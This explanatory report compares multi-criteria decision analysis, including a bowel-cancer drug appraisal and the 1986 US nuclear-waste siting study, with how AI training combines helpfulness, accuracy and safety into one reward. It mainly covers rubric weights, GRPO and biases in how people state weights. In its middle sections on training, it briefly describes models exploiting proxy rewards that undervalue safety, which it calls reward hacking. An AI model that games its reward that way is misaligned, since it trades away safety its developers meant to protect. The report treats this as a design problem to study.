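# What multi-criteria decision analysis teaches about combining several values into one AI reward

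## How public appraisal and AI training combine several values into one score

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a set of methods for comparing options, such as drugs, building sites or policies, when several things matter and no option is best on all of them. A criterion is one of the values on which analysts score the options, such as safety, cost or length of survival. In most applications, analysts combine each option's criterion scores into a single number, a step called scalarization, and rank the options by that number. Analysts have used MCDA for decades to site dams and power plants, and more recently to appraise medicines.

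Developers of AI language models face a similar problem. They want responses to be helpful, accurate and safe, but the common training algorithms accept only one number per response, so somebody has to decide how to combine the values into that number. MCDA practitioners have been making this kind of decision for much longer and have had time to find out where it goes wrong.

### The steps of an appraisal

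Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, list eight steps that MCDA methods share. Analysts define the decision, choose the criteria, measure how each option performs, convert the measurements into scores, weight the criteria, calculate a total, deal with uncertainty, and interpret the result. Measuring and scoring are easy to confuse. Analysts might measure that patients on a drug live for a median of 10.4 months, but to give that result 49 points out of 100, someone has to judge how good 10.4 months is.

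*Multiple criteria decision analysis in the context of health technology assessment* (Angelis, Montibeller and colleagues, 2017) applies the steps to a simulated appraisal of three treatments for bowel cancer that had spread and that chemotherapy had already failed to control. The treatments were cetuximab, panitumumab, and aflibercept together with a chemotherapy mix called FOLFIRI. Thirteen people, including oncologists, health economists, a pharmacist, a patient and a carer, met in London in April 2015 to compare them, using mostly evidence that England's medicines appraisal body, NICE, had already reviewed.

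The researchers proposed 18 criteria, and the participants removed nine. They split evenly over whether to keep two of the innovation criteria, which stayed in so that the group could test their effect at the end. For overall survival, a score of 0 meant 6.2 months, the figure for supportive care alone, and 100 meant 14.9 months, 10% above the best of the three drugs. Participants described in words how large the difference between two levels was, and software converted their descriptions into numbers. They set the weights by swing weighting, which means judging how much a move from the bottom reference level to the top one is worth on each criterion.

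The total is an additive score. For an option x with n criteria,

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's performance on criterion i, vᵢ converts that performance into a score, and wᵢ is the weight, the rate at which points on one criterion exchange for points on another. The weights add up to 1, or to 100 if one prefers percentages. These are the scores and weights from the London meeting:

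| Criterion | Weight (%) | Aflibercept + FOLFIRI | Cetuximab | Panitumumab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 29 | 83.9 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| Quality of life | 13 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Survival without progression | 5 | 90.3 | 51.4 | 55.6 |
| Severe (grade 4) adverse events | 23 | −117.9 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| First drug in its chemical class | 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| New uses in phase 3 trials | 2 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 19.4 |
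| New uses already authorized | 3 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Convenience of dosing | 7 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| Medical costs other than the drug | 12 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 78.9 |
| **Additive score** | 100 | **14.4** | **45.7** | **42.3** |

Aflibercept ranked last even though it did best on survival. Grade 4 adverse events occurred in 21% of its patients, and the zero point on that scale was 10%, so its score on that criterion was far below zero. After weighting, that score subtracted 27.4 points from its total, more than the roughly 24 points that survival added.

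The last step is a sensitivity check, in which the analysts change the inputs to see whether the ranking holds. Angelis and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, and no change of 50% or less altered the order. The smallest change that did was raising the weight on dosing convenience from 7 to 11.8, which put panitumumab ahead of cetuximab. For aflibercept to overtake cetuximab, the weight on severe adverse events would have to drop from 23.3 to 5.6. These results are fairly reassuring about the weights, but less so about the inputs as a whole, since no trial had compared all three treatments directly. The order also conflicts with the conventional measure, cost per year of healthy life gained, on which aflibercept was the best value of the three. The researchers attribute part of the discrepancy to the score of −118 and its large weight, and they concede that readers could see this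 as a limitation of the study.

### Five sites for nuclear waste

The environmental case is older. In 1986 the U.S. Department of Energy had to choose three of five candidate sites to study in detail for the country's first underground store for high-level radioactive waste. Each study would cost upward of $500 million (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986). The department's analysts followed six steps much like those above, but they also wrote scenarios for the period after the store closed, such as a fault moving or somebody drilling into the site, and gave each one a probability.

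They took care to keep facts and values apart. Panels of technical specialists estimated what would happen at each site, while four senior managers decided how much each kind of harm mattered, and neither side saw the other's figures until the analysts combined them. For the period before closure the managers put everything on a scale of dollars. One expected death among the public counted as much as $4 million of extra cost, and one percentage point of damage to the scenery as much as $1 million. The analysts then multiplied and added across 14 criteria. In millions of dollars, with lower totals better:

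| Site | Harm to people, environment and communities | Building and transport costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

Hanford ranked last of the five sites even though it did the least harm, because costs differed between sites by billions of dollars and everything else by at most $158 million. Safety after closure barely affected the ranking, since all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 on a scale where 100 was the best possible. When the analysts used a second pair of weights to combine the periods before and after closure, Hanford stayed fifth at every weighting they tried, under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions.

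The department then recommended Hanford anyway, along with Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith County, and dropped Richton Dome, which had ranked second. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation By The Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites For Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons. Official siting guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations, and the cost estimates were still rough. Choosing sites in three kinds of rock would also protect against a flaw common to one kind, a benefit that no score for a single site could capture. Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County are both salt.

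A National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the analysis thought the method's main use was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". By that standard the analysis succeeded, because it showed how completely cost determined the result. A sceptic could answer that an agency free to regroup the criteria after seeing the totals can justify many different shortlists. Both views allow a person to use judgment in going from the score to the decision. Suzumura and colleagues likewise say that frameworks of this kind are not algorithms that produce automated decisions.

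### Families of method

Adding up scores is only one way to run an MCDA. Suzumura and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Value measurement models give each option a total, as in both cases above. Outranking models compare options in pairs and favor one over the other if it is better on enough criteria and not much worse on any single criterion. Reference-level models, such as goal programming, choose the option closest to a set of target levels.

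Value measurement is the most widely used family of multi-criteria methods in health, and within it the usual choice is an additive score, or weighted sum. *Developing composite indices of geographical access and need for nursing home care*, an Irish application, says that a weighted sum is easy to compute and that people find it easier to understand than the alternatives. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies*, a scoping review, found that the weighted sum was the most common method, but only 20 studies used it, or 28.2% of those covered. The next most common method appeared in nine studies, and a tenth of the studies did not report which method they had used.

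The additive score's popularity is also weak evidence that it suits the problems it is used for. Oliveira, Mataloto and Kanavos (2019), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, reviewed 129 articles and found that fewer than a quarter met good practice in discussing their model's assumptions. One such assumption is that a good score on one criterion can fully offset a bad score on another. Wyss, Lienert and Aubry (2026), in *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity*, asked the clinical experts helping them score complications about that assumption. All of the experts rejected it, and the researchers switched to a different formula.

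### How AI training arrives at one number

Language models first learn by predicting text. Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response and receives a numerical score for it, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Many of the qualities people want in a response can't be scored with a simple formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic solution in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number for the response's overall quality. Third, they train the first model to score well with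 the reward model. The reward model's score combines helpfulness, accuracy, tone and everything else that influenced the human raters. Nobody specifies how much each quality counts toward that score, and it is hard to work out after training.

Developers can instead use a judge model, a language model they instruct in ordinary words to evaluate responses. They can ask it for one overall verdict or give it a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for a good response to the prompt at hand. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) express the rubric reward as the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. This is the same additive score used in the cancer and nuclear waste cases, applied to a response instead of a drug or a site.

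In practice the judge often gives a bare yes or no on each criterion, and developers normalize the sum so that prompts with long and short checklists stay comparable. If mₖ is 1 when the judge finds that response y to prompt x meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

R(x, y) = Σ wₖmₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first two criteria and fails the third. Its reward is (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8. Rubrics can also list faults to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which faults carry negative weights and the reward still runs from 0 to 1. *MetaRubric* (2026) handles faults by giving each criterion a reference value bₖ of 0 or 1. It subtracts B = Σ wₖbₖ from the weighted sum and divides the result by the remaining weight, Σ wₖ − B. A response whose verdicts match the reference values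 then earns 0, and one that meets every criterion earns 1.

The appeal of a rubric is that developers can see what went into the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubrics as a generalization of the simplest reward, a check of whether the final answer is correct, which is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. That check has only two possible results, while ten yes-or-no criteria allow up to 1,024 different totals. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds that a missing element lowers the reward by exactly its weighted contribution, and that a judge's random errors on separate criteria partly average out. However, adding the criteria into one total discards most of this detail. Two responses that fail on different criteria can get the same total, and the training algorithm then cannot distinguish them.

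AI training also uses rules other than weighted sums. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 methods and explicitly label only two as weighted sums. Others learn the combination from data or multiply scores across the steps of an argument. Researchers in the field still usually write the combination as a weighted sum, which is the form with the clearest parallel in MCDA.

The algorithm that most often appears in the same table is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets its reward. As *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) sets out, GRPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

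Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes response j more likely if Aⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the formula keep each adjustment small and stop the model from drifting too far from where it started. Aⱼ depends only on how a response's score compares with the others in its group, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A five-point lead when the scores are close together can matter as much as a fifty-point lead when they are spread out.

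### Three responses to one prompt

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a model has written three responses, P, Q and R, to the same prompt. A judge has scored each response from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and the developers have given these criteria weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

| Response | Helpfulness (0.5) | Accuracy (0.3) | Safety (0.2) | Additive score |
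|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 90 | 20 | 78.5 |
| Q | 70 | 75 | 80 | 73.5 |
| R | 60 | 70 | 90 | 69.0 |

P has the highest score, although it is by far the least safe of the three. Compared with Q, it gains 12.5 points on helpfulness and 4.5 on accuracy, and loses 12 on safety. If these three responses form a GRPO group, the average score is 73.7, and the formula gives P about +1.25, Q about −0.04 and R about −1.20. Training would therefore push the model towards responses like P and away from responses like R, the safest, while Q would have almost no effect.

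How much this matters depends partly on how the number is used. In the example it is a training reward, which the algorithm calculates for every response it samples and acts on immediately, without anyone reviewing or overruling each score. Developers might instead use the same sum as a release score, which combines a finished model's average results in tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety to help them decide whether to release it. This is much closer to traditional MCDA, because there are few options and people can examine the results behind the total and overrule it, as the Department of Energy did with Hanford.

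Training also differs in that the model changes in whatever direction raises its total score, whereas a drug's rate of adverse events does not change when a committee publishes its weights. For this reason, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the rubric reward as a proxy for what developers want, and Lambert warns that training can optimize a proxy too far. If the sum undervalues safety, a committee that relies on it may make one bad choice, but a model in training will keep producing responses that exploit that error.

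A sensitivity check on the example shows that the result is close. If the weight on safety rises from 0.20 to a little over 0.26, and the weights on helpfulness and accuracy stay in the same proportion to each other, Q overtakes P. Above roughly 0.45, R comes first. The developers may therefore have chosen the wrong weights. But they may have meant the weights they chose and be willing to give up 60 points of safety for 25 of helpfulness and 15 of accuracy, in which case P should win. Or they may think that a response scoring 20 on safety should not win, however helpful it is, and then it is unclear whether any set of weights could represent that view.

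## What a weight means

In an additive score, the weights determine how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. In the example of P, Q and R, an extra point of helpfulness adds 0.5 to the total and an extra point of safety adds 0.2, so one point of helpfulness is worth 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, points of safety. A model in training can therefore lose up to 2.5 points of safety for every point of helpfulness it gains without lowering its reward. One point of accuracy is worth 1.5 points of safety.

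*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. P beats Q through such a trade-off, because its leads on helpfulness and accuracy are together worth 85 points of safety and it is only 60 points less safe.

The sensitivity check put Q ahead once the safety weight passed about 0.26. To derive that figure, call the safety weight s and keep the other two weights in the proportion 5 to 3. Helpfulness then gets 0.625(1 − s) and accuracy 0.375(1 − s), and P's lead over Q is

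25 × 0.625(1 − s) + 15 × 0.375(1 − s) − 60s = 21.25 − 81.25s

The lead reaches zero when s is 21.25/81.25, or about 26%. At that point, one point of helpfulness offsets about 1.8 points of safety instead of 2.5. Developers can probably argue about that rate more usefully than about whether safety should have a weight of 20% or 26%.

In an additive score, a criterion's weight applies equally across its whole scale. A fall in safety from 95 to 90 lowers the score as much as a fall from 25 to 20, however accurate the response is. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a UK government manual, an additive score is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. Analysts can spot this dependence when participants won't compare two criteria because "it depends" on another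 one.

### Importance and voting power

A criterion's weight should reflect how much the difference between its worst and best levels under consideration matters. People often take it to measure how important the criterion is in general. The Government Analysis Function treats this as a beginner's mistake and rules out weights that participants set from the names of the criteria alone. In its example, participants may give safety a very high weight because safety matters so much to them, even though the worst and best levels under consideration are almost equally safe.

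The weights in the London cancer appraisal likewise make sense only with their ranges. Overall survival had a weight of 29% for the full range from 6.2 to 14.9 months, so each extra month added about 3.3 points to a drug's total. Quality of life had a weight of 13%, but all three treatments scored 15 on it, so it didn't affect their order.

Outranking methods use weights differently. In the ELECTRE family, the best known of these methods, the option that is clearly better on a criterion gets that criterion's full weight. P is better on helpfulness and accuracy, so it gets a combined weight of 0.8, while Q gets 0.2 for being better on safety. These totals would be the same if P led on helpfulness by 10 points instead of 25, as long as the analysts still considered 10 points a real difference. The weights work like votes and don't specify how much extra helpfulness would make up for a loss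 of safety. For this reason, ELECTRE methods don't need scales with comparable units, as *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* explains. A group that has agreed on such weights also can't simply reuse them in an additive score.

### The same weights on different scales

Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009) warn in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* that, with additive scores, changing the scale used to score a criterion can change the ranking of the options even if every weight stays the same.

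This happens easily with P, Q and R. Suppose the developers notice that the safety scores run only from 20 to 90, and stretch the scale so that 20 becomes 0 and 90 becomes 100. No response has become any safer. Or suppose they stretch all three scales in this way, so that the worst response on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100. The weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 throughout:

| Scales | Original safety points that one original point of helpfulness buys | P | Q | R |
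|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge scored them | 2.5 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| Safety stretched | 1.75 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| All three stretched | 5 | 80.0 | 38.9 | 20.0 |

Stretching only the safety scale puts Q narrowly ahead, while stretching all three scales gives P a large lead. This happens because replacing each score v on a criterion with av + b makes every difference between options on that criterion a times as large. Adding b shifts all the options equally, so it can't change their order, but multiplying by a has the same effect as multiplying the criterion's weight by a. To preserve the ranking, analysts have to divide the weight by a. Stretching a 70-point difference in safety scores to 100 points makes a about 1.43, so the weight on safety should fall from 0.2 to 0.14 before the analysts rescale the weights to add up to 1.

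*Uses and Misuses of Multi-Criteria Decision Matrix (MCDA) in Environmental Decision-Making*, a 2012 article by Steele and colleagues, states that "criteria weights, taken on their own, are meaningless", as quoted in a blog summary. According to the summary, the article mainly criticizes the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method in which participants compare criteria two at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. This obscures the link between weights and scales.

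Analysts can set the ends of a scale at the worst and best of the options at hand (a local scale) or at the worst and best outcomes they think possible (a global scale). Monat (2009) favors global scales in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* because local ones tend to overemphasize small differences. But Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) note in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* that the extremes of a global scale are hard to identify. A judge model's 0-to-100 safety scale looks global, but nobody knows how much harm separates its two ends unless the developers describe a response that would score 0.

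### How to ask for an exchange rate

Swing weighting and the trade-off procedure both build the ranges into the questions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) describe the steps of each in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*. In swing weighting, the analyst asks participants to imagine having an option at the worst level on every criterion. They choose the criterion they would most like to move to its best level and give that move 100 points. They then give fewer points to the next most valuable move, and so on until every criterion has points. The analyst divides each criterion's points by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

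Suppose the developers do this for the ranges that P, Q and R cover. They would first move safety from 20 to 90 and give that change 100 points. They give 50 points to moving helpfulness from 60 to 95, and 25 to moving accuracy from 70 to 90. These points give weights of 0.57 for safety, 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.14 for accuracy. On the stretched scales, Q now scores 60.7, R 57.1 and P 42.9.

In the trade-off procedure, the analyst describes two imaginary options that differ on only two criteria. One response might score 95 on helpfulness and 20 on safety, and the other 60 on helpfulness and 90 on safety. If the developers prefer the safer response, the analyst lowers its safety score until they find the two equally good. Suppose that happens at 55. The two totals must then be equal, so on the original scales

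95w(helpfulness) + 20w(safety) = 60w(helpfulness) + 55w(safety)

This gives helpfulness and safety the same weight. The analyst then repeats the question for accuracy and safety. If 20 points of accuracy are worth 17.5 points of safety, the weight on accuracy is 0.875 times the weight on safety. The three weights must add up to 1, so helpfulness and safety each get about 0.35 and accuracy gets about 0.30.

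These answers express the same preferences as the swing answers. Safety has a weight of 0.57 if its scale runs from 20 to 90 and 0.35 if it runs from 0 to 100. Both sets of weights rank Q first, R second and P last.

The trade-off procedure takes more work if the analyst wants to check for contradictions. With n criteria, it needs at least n − 1 answers, but comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or 66 for 12 criteria. Swing weighting needs about one judgment per criterion. Real participants are less consistent than these imaginary developers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, evaluate jobs they were considering, using five methods including these two. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of them.

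Many other methods don't show participants the ranges. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examines the weights in 61 environmental and energy cases and cites a wind-farm study as a warning. That study used Simos' cards, a method in which people arrange cards naming the criteria in order of importance. The options differed by one point on public acceptance, from 4.5 to 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, and by 117 million euros in investment cost. One stakeholder weighted the point of acceptance seven times as heavily as the 117 million euros. If the weights were exchange rates, that person would have valued one point of public acceptance at 819 million euros.

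Every study in the sample that used Simos' cards combined them with outranking methods, in which a weight can be a number of votes. So the stakeholder may have meant, more reasonably, that public acceptance should have seven times as many votes as cost, with no price in mind. It is still odd for such a small difference in acceptance to carry that many votes.

In another case, participants rated importance directly and gave economic objectives a low weight. The most expensive option then ranked first, which surprised two stakeholders. But a low weight on cost isn't always a mistake. Marttunen and colleagues also cite a wastewater study in which the cheaper system saved too little money to justify its environmental damage. They concede that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether those weights match what people want.

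### Weight and influence in a reward

Suppose a model's responses to some set of prompts score between 85 and 90 on safety and between 50 and 100 on helpfulness. The weights are still 0.2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, so the nominal ratio is 2.5 to 1. But differences in helpfulness can change the reward by up to 0.5 × 50, or 25 points, while differences in safety can change it by at most 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, so the effective ratio is 25 to 1.

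The exchange rate is still 2.5 points of safety for one of helpfulness, so whether the weights are wrong depends on what the developers meant. If they meant to set that rate, and five points of safety really are a small matter, the weights are right. If they meant safety to have 40% as much influence on training as helpfulness, they need weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, which make one point of safety worth four of helpfulness. No single pair of weights satisfies both intentions. The reason the safety scores are so close together also matters. The responses may all be about equally safe, or the judge may give nearly everything a score in the high eighties, including the occasional response with a dangerous sentence in it.

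The same thing happens with averages as with extremes. If the two criteria vary independently, with standard deviations σ(h) for helpfulness and σ(s) for safety, the variance of the reward is

0.5²σ(h)² + 0.2²σ(s)²

With standard deviations of 15 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety, the reward's variance is 56.25 + 0.09, so helpfulness accounts for 99.8% of it. The correlation between safety and the reward is 0.04, so safety would have almost no effect on which responses GRPO reinforces. If the judge scores helpfulness erratically, its errors add to the variance too, so helpfulness scores can dominate the reward even when the responses are about equally helpful.

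Some developers rescale each component to a common spread before they weight it. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) did this when training models to turn music files into readable code. But the exchange rate between raw scores then changes from one group of responses to the next.

Rubrics can still have this problem, even though a yes-or-no criterion has a fixed range from fail to pass and its weight is the value of that swing. A label such as "5 points" doesn't describe what failing looks like. A medical response can fail the criterion "gives the correct dose" by omitting the dose or by giving ten times the right amount, and whoever chose the weight may have thought of only one of these.

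The label "essential" is also misleading when scores are added together. In the earlier rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the 5-point criterion earns 0.5, and so does one that fails it and meets the other two. In the ordinary sense of "essential", meeting lesser criteria shouldn't make up for failing an essential one. Equal weights don't avoid this problem, because they are exchange rates too. Kim and colleagues scored readability with 12 equally weighted checks, so passing a check on formatting could make up for failing one on musical structure.

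Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that points express how much a criterion should count, not how well it distinguishes the responses the model is currently writing. If a fraction p of responses passes a criterion with weight w, the criterion contributes w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the sum, again assuming that criteria vary independently. A 5-point criterion that 99% of responses pass contributes about 0.25, while a 2-point criterion that half of them pass contributes 1. The rare response that fails the 5-point criterion still loses five points, but training will usually be responding to differences on the 2-point one.

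### Stated weights and fitted weights

Developers can also get weights without asking anyone to state them. From the kind of pairwise preferences that train a reward model, they can fit the weights that best predict people's choices. A common model is

probability that a person prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two responses' scores on criterion i, and βᵢ is the fitted weight. Dividing one β by another gives an exchange rate. For example, if people split evenly between P and Q, the model fits that pair best when D is zero, which means 25 points of helpfulness plus 15 of accuracy are worth 60 points of safety.

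Fitting solves the problem that Steele and colleagues described. If the developers stretch the safety scale and fit the weights again, the weight on safety shrinks by the same factor, and the predicted choices stay the same. Fitting also reduces people's tendency to adjust their weights too little when a range changes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that this error was smaller with a regression procedure than when people stated ratios directly, but it did not disappear.

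Fitting the weights can't make up for comparisons that contain too little information. If safety varied only between 85 and 90 in the pairs that people judged, their choices are weak evidence of how much they value safety. If the standard deviation of the safety scores were 1.5 instead of 15, the developers would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate the weight equally well. Even then, they would be guessing if they applied that weight to a response that scores 20 on safety. If the more helpful responses are nearly always the more accurate ones, the fit can't separate the weights of helpfulness and accuracy. If confident prose impresses the raters, the fit will give more weight to whichever criteria correlate with it. And when a weighted sum is used in training, a criterion that hardly varies still has hardly any influence, even if its weight was fitted.

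Yazdani and colleagues fit weights to a different kind of evidence, the pattern of passes and fails across a rubric. Their method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from the questions the student answers correctly. It assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z, and that its chance of passing criterion j is

F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. The reward is the most plausible value of z given all the verdicts. In one version of the model, this reward ranks responses by a weighted sum that uses the discriminations as weights instead of the rubric's points. Yazdani and colleagues use another version, in which difficulty also affects the ranking.

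Across four datasets, a small language model trained this way met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the rubric's points. That measure counts every criterion equally, so it doesn't show whether the model did better on the criteria with the most points, and each figure comes from a single training run. Fitting the discriminations also barely improved predictions of one verdict from the others. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, the predictions scored 79.5 with fitted discriminations and 79.4 with every discrimination fixed at 1.

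The assumption of a single quality is a bigger limitation. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics on which a better response is more likely to pass each criterion, which is plausible for a list of checks on a chemistry answer. That condition fails when values conflict, as in P, Q and R, where more helpful responses are less safe. If responses that pass the other criteria tend to fail the safety criterion, the method would give that criterion a low discrimination, and so little weight, however much the developers care about safety.

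## Errors people make when they state weights

People who understand what a weight means still make systematic errors when they state one. Researchers usually look for these errors by collecting weights twice. Between rounds, they change something that should not affect the weights, such as how the criteria are grouped, or something that should shift them by a known amount, such as the range of a criterion. If the difference between the two sets isn't what it should be, at least one set must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

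### Ranges and splits

In experiments, people often adjust a weight too little when the range of its criterion changes, an error called range insensitivity. In an example from Marttunen and colleagues, a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from €100,000 to €500,000. If people value a euro as much as before, cost should now get five times as much weight relative to the other criteria.

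The same error could easily happen with model responses. Suppose developers value a point of safety as much as a point of helpfulness, and both criteria vary by 10 points in one batch of responses, so they give the two equal weights. In the next batch, safety varies by 70 points and helpfulness still by 10, so safety should get seven times the weight of helpfulness. If the developers raise it to only three times, they count a point of safety as 0.43 points of helpfulness, even though they still value the two equally.

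Splitting bias occurs when presenting a criterion as several narrower ones changes its total weight, usually by increasing it. Analysts often arrange criteria in a tree, with broad ones such as "environment" above narrow ones such as "water quality". In flat weighting, participants weight all the narrow criteria side by side. In hierarchical weighting, they weight the broad criteria, then the narrow ones within each branch, and the analysts multiply the two weights. Most of the evidence on splitting comes from flat weighting. Marttunen and colleagues identified five studies that focused on it, and all five found that splitting changed the weights.

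Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could remove the bias. They had local residents and university students weight the criteria for a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, using differently structured trees. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all residents showed it, and the total weight residents gave a broad criterion grew in proportion to the number of narrower criteria under it.

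So training did not solve the problem for the people who lived by the lake, and it may not have helped the students much either. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimize the bias. That makes the totals match, but matching totals are weak evidence that the weights express what the students cared about.

Splitting a criterion also affects individuals differently. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that it can lower a person's weight on the criterion as well as raise it. In one example, a group's average weight on a criterion was about 0.5 when participants weighted it as a whole and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts. One member gave it nearly the same weight both ways, 0.77 for the whole and 0.79 for the parts.

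### Branches of unequal size

Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same errors in real projects. They examined 230 weight profiles from 61 environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. A profile is either one participant's set of weights or the average for a group. Most of the cases used hierarchical weighting.

When criteria are grouped into branches of unequal size, researchers have found an asymmetry bias, in which each criterion gets less weight if it shares its branch with many others. Suppose branch A contains two criteria and branch B contains five, and all seven are equally valuable. B should then get 2.5 times as much weight as A. People who compare the two branches without counting their criteria will probably give B less than that, which leaves each criterion in B with too little weight.

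To test for this, the researchers took 103 profiles from 23 cases with unequal branches and compared the average weight of a criterion in the smallest branch with the average in the largest. The smallest branch had the higher average in 71% of the profiles. In 32% of the profiles, the ratio between these averages was within 30% of the ratio between the branch sizes, which is roughly what we would see if people gave each branch the same total weight regardless of how many criteria it had.

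This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers did not have people weight the same criteria in two different trees. Analysts may leave a major concern whole and break up minor ones, in which case the higher weights on criteria in smaller branches are justified. The profiles also aren't independent, since a single case could contribute up to 25 of them.

The researchers also report that the top-weighted criterion was in the smallest branch in 85% of cases, but this covers only the 20 profiles in which that criterion's branch did not itself have the highest weight (17 of 20). A criterion can hardly come first from a lower-weighted branch unless it shares that branch with few others, so much of this result follows from dividing a branch's weight among its criteria. Across all 65 profiles in the test, the top criterion was in the smallest branch 42 times, or 65%.

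### Are stated weights too equal?

Equalizing bias is the tendency to give all criteria similar weights. Marttunen and colleagues looked for it in 96 profiles from ten cases with two to four broad criteria, and found no evidence of it. The lowest weight in a profile averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The lowest weight was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of the profiles. They also checked 55 profiles in which the broad criteria were economic, social and environmental, where equal weights might seem the diplomatic choice, and found that only five had nearly equal weights.

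Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, reached a different result in an experiment where 146 university students weighted criteria for choosing a means of transport. The students used five methods, with and without arranging the criteria in a hierarchy. Swing weighting, point allocation (dividing a fixed budget of points) and a rating method called SMART showed more equalizing bias than AHP and the best-worst method, which both compare criteria in pairs. Using a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five methods.

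These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the real cases used hierarchical weighting, a method that reduced the bias in the experiment. Stakeholders in a dispute over a river also tend to have stronger opinions than students choosing between a bus and a train. The two studies may also measure different things, because weights can be far from equal and still be closer to equal than they should be.

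Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a mechanism that would produce such weights. They suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally within each part of the tree, then adjust toward what they really think, but not far enough. Weights that employees of an electric utility gave for environmental and economic criteria fitted this account. A simple way to write the idea is

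stated weight = (1 − a)/n + a × intended weight

where n is the number of criteria that the person weights together and a is the share of the full adjustment that the person makes. Suppose a is 0.6 and someone's intended weights on three criteria are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The stated weights will be about 0.55, 0.25 and 0.19. The highest is still almost three times the lowest, so these weights would pass the test that Marttunen and colleagues used. But the intended ratio was seven to one.

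The same formula also produces the two errors that depend on the tree. If someone values safety and style equally and each is a single criterion, the stated weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which is correct. If an analyst splits style into ten equal parts and the person weights all eleven criteria side by side, safety's weight falls to 0.34 and style's total rises to 0.66. For branches A and B in the earlier example, the stated weights are 0.37 and 0.63 instead of 0.29 and 0.71. Each criterion in A then gets 0.19 and each in B gets 0.13, although all seven should get 0.14.

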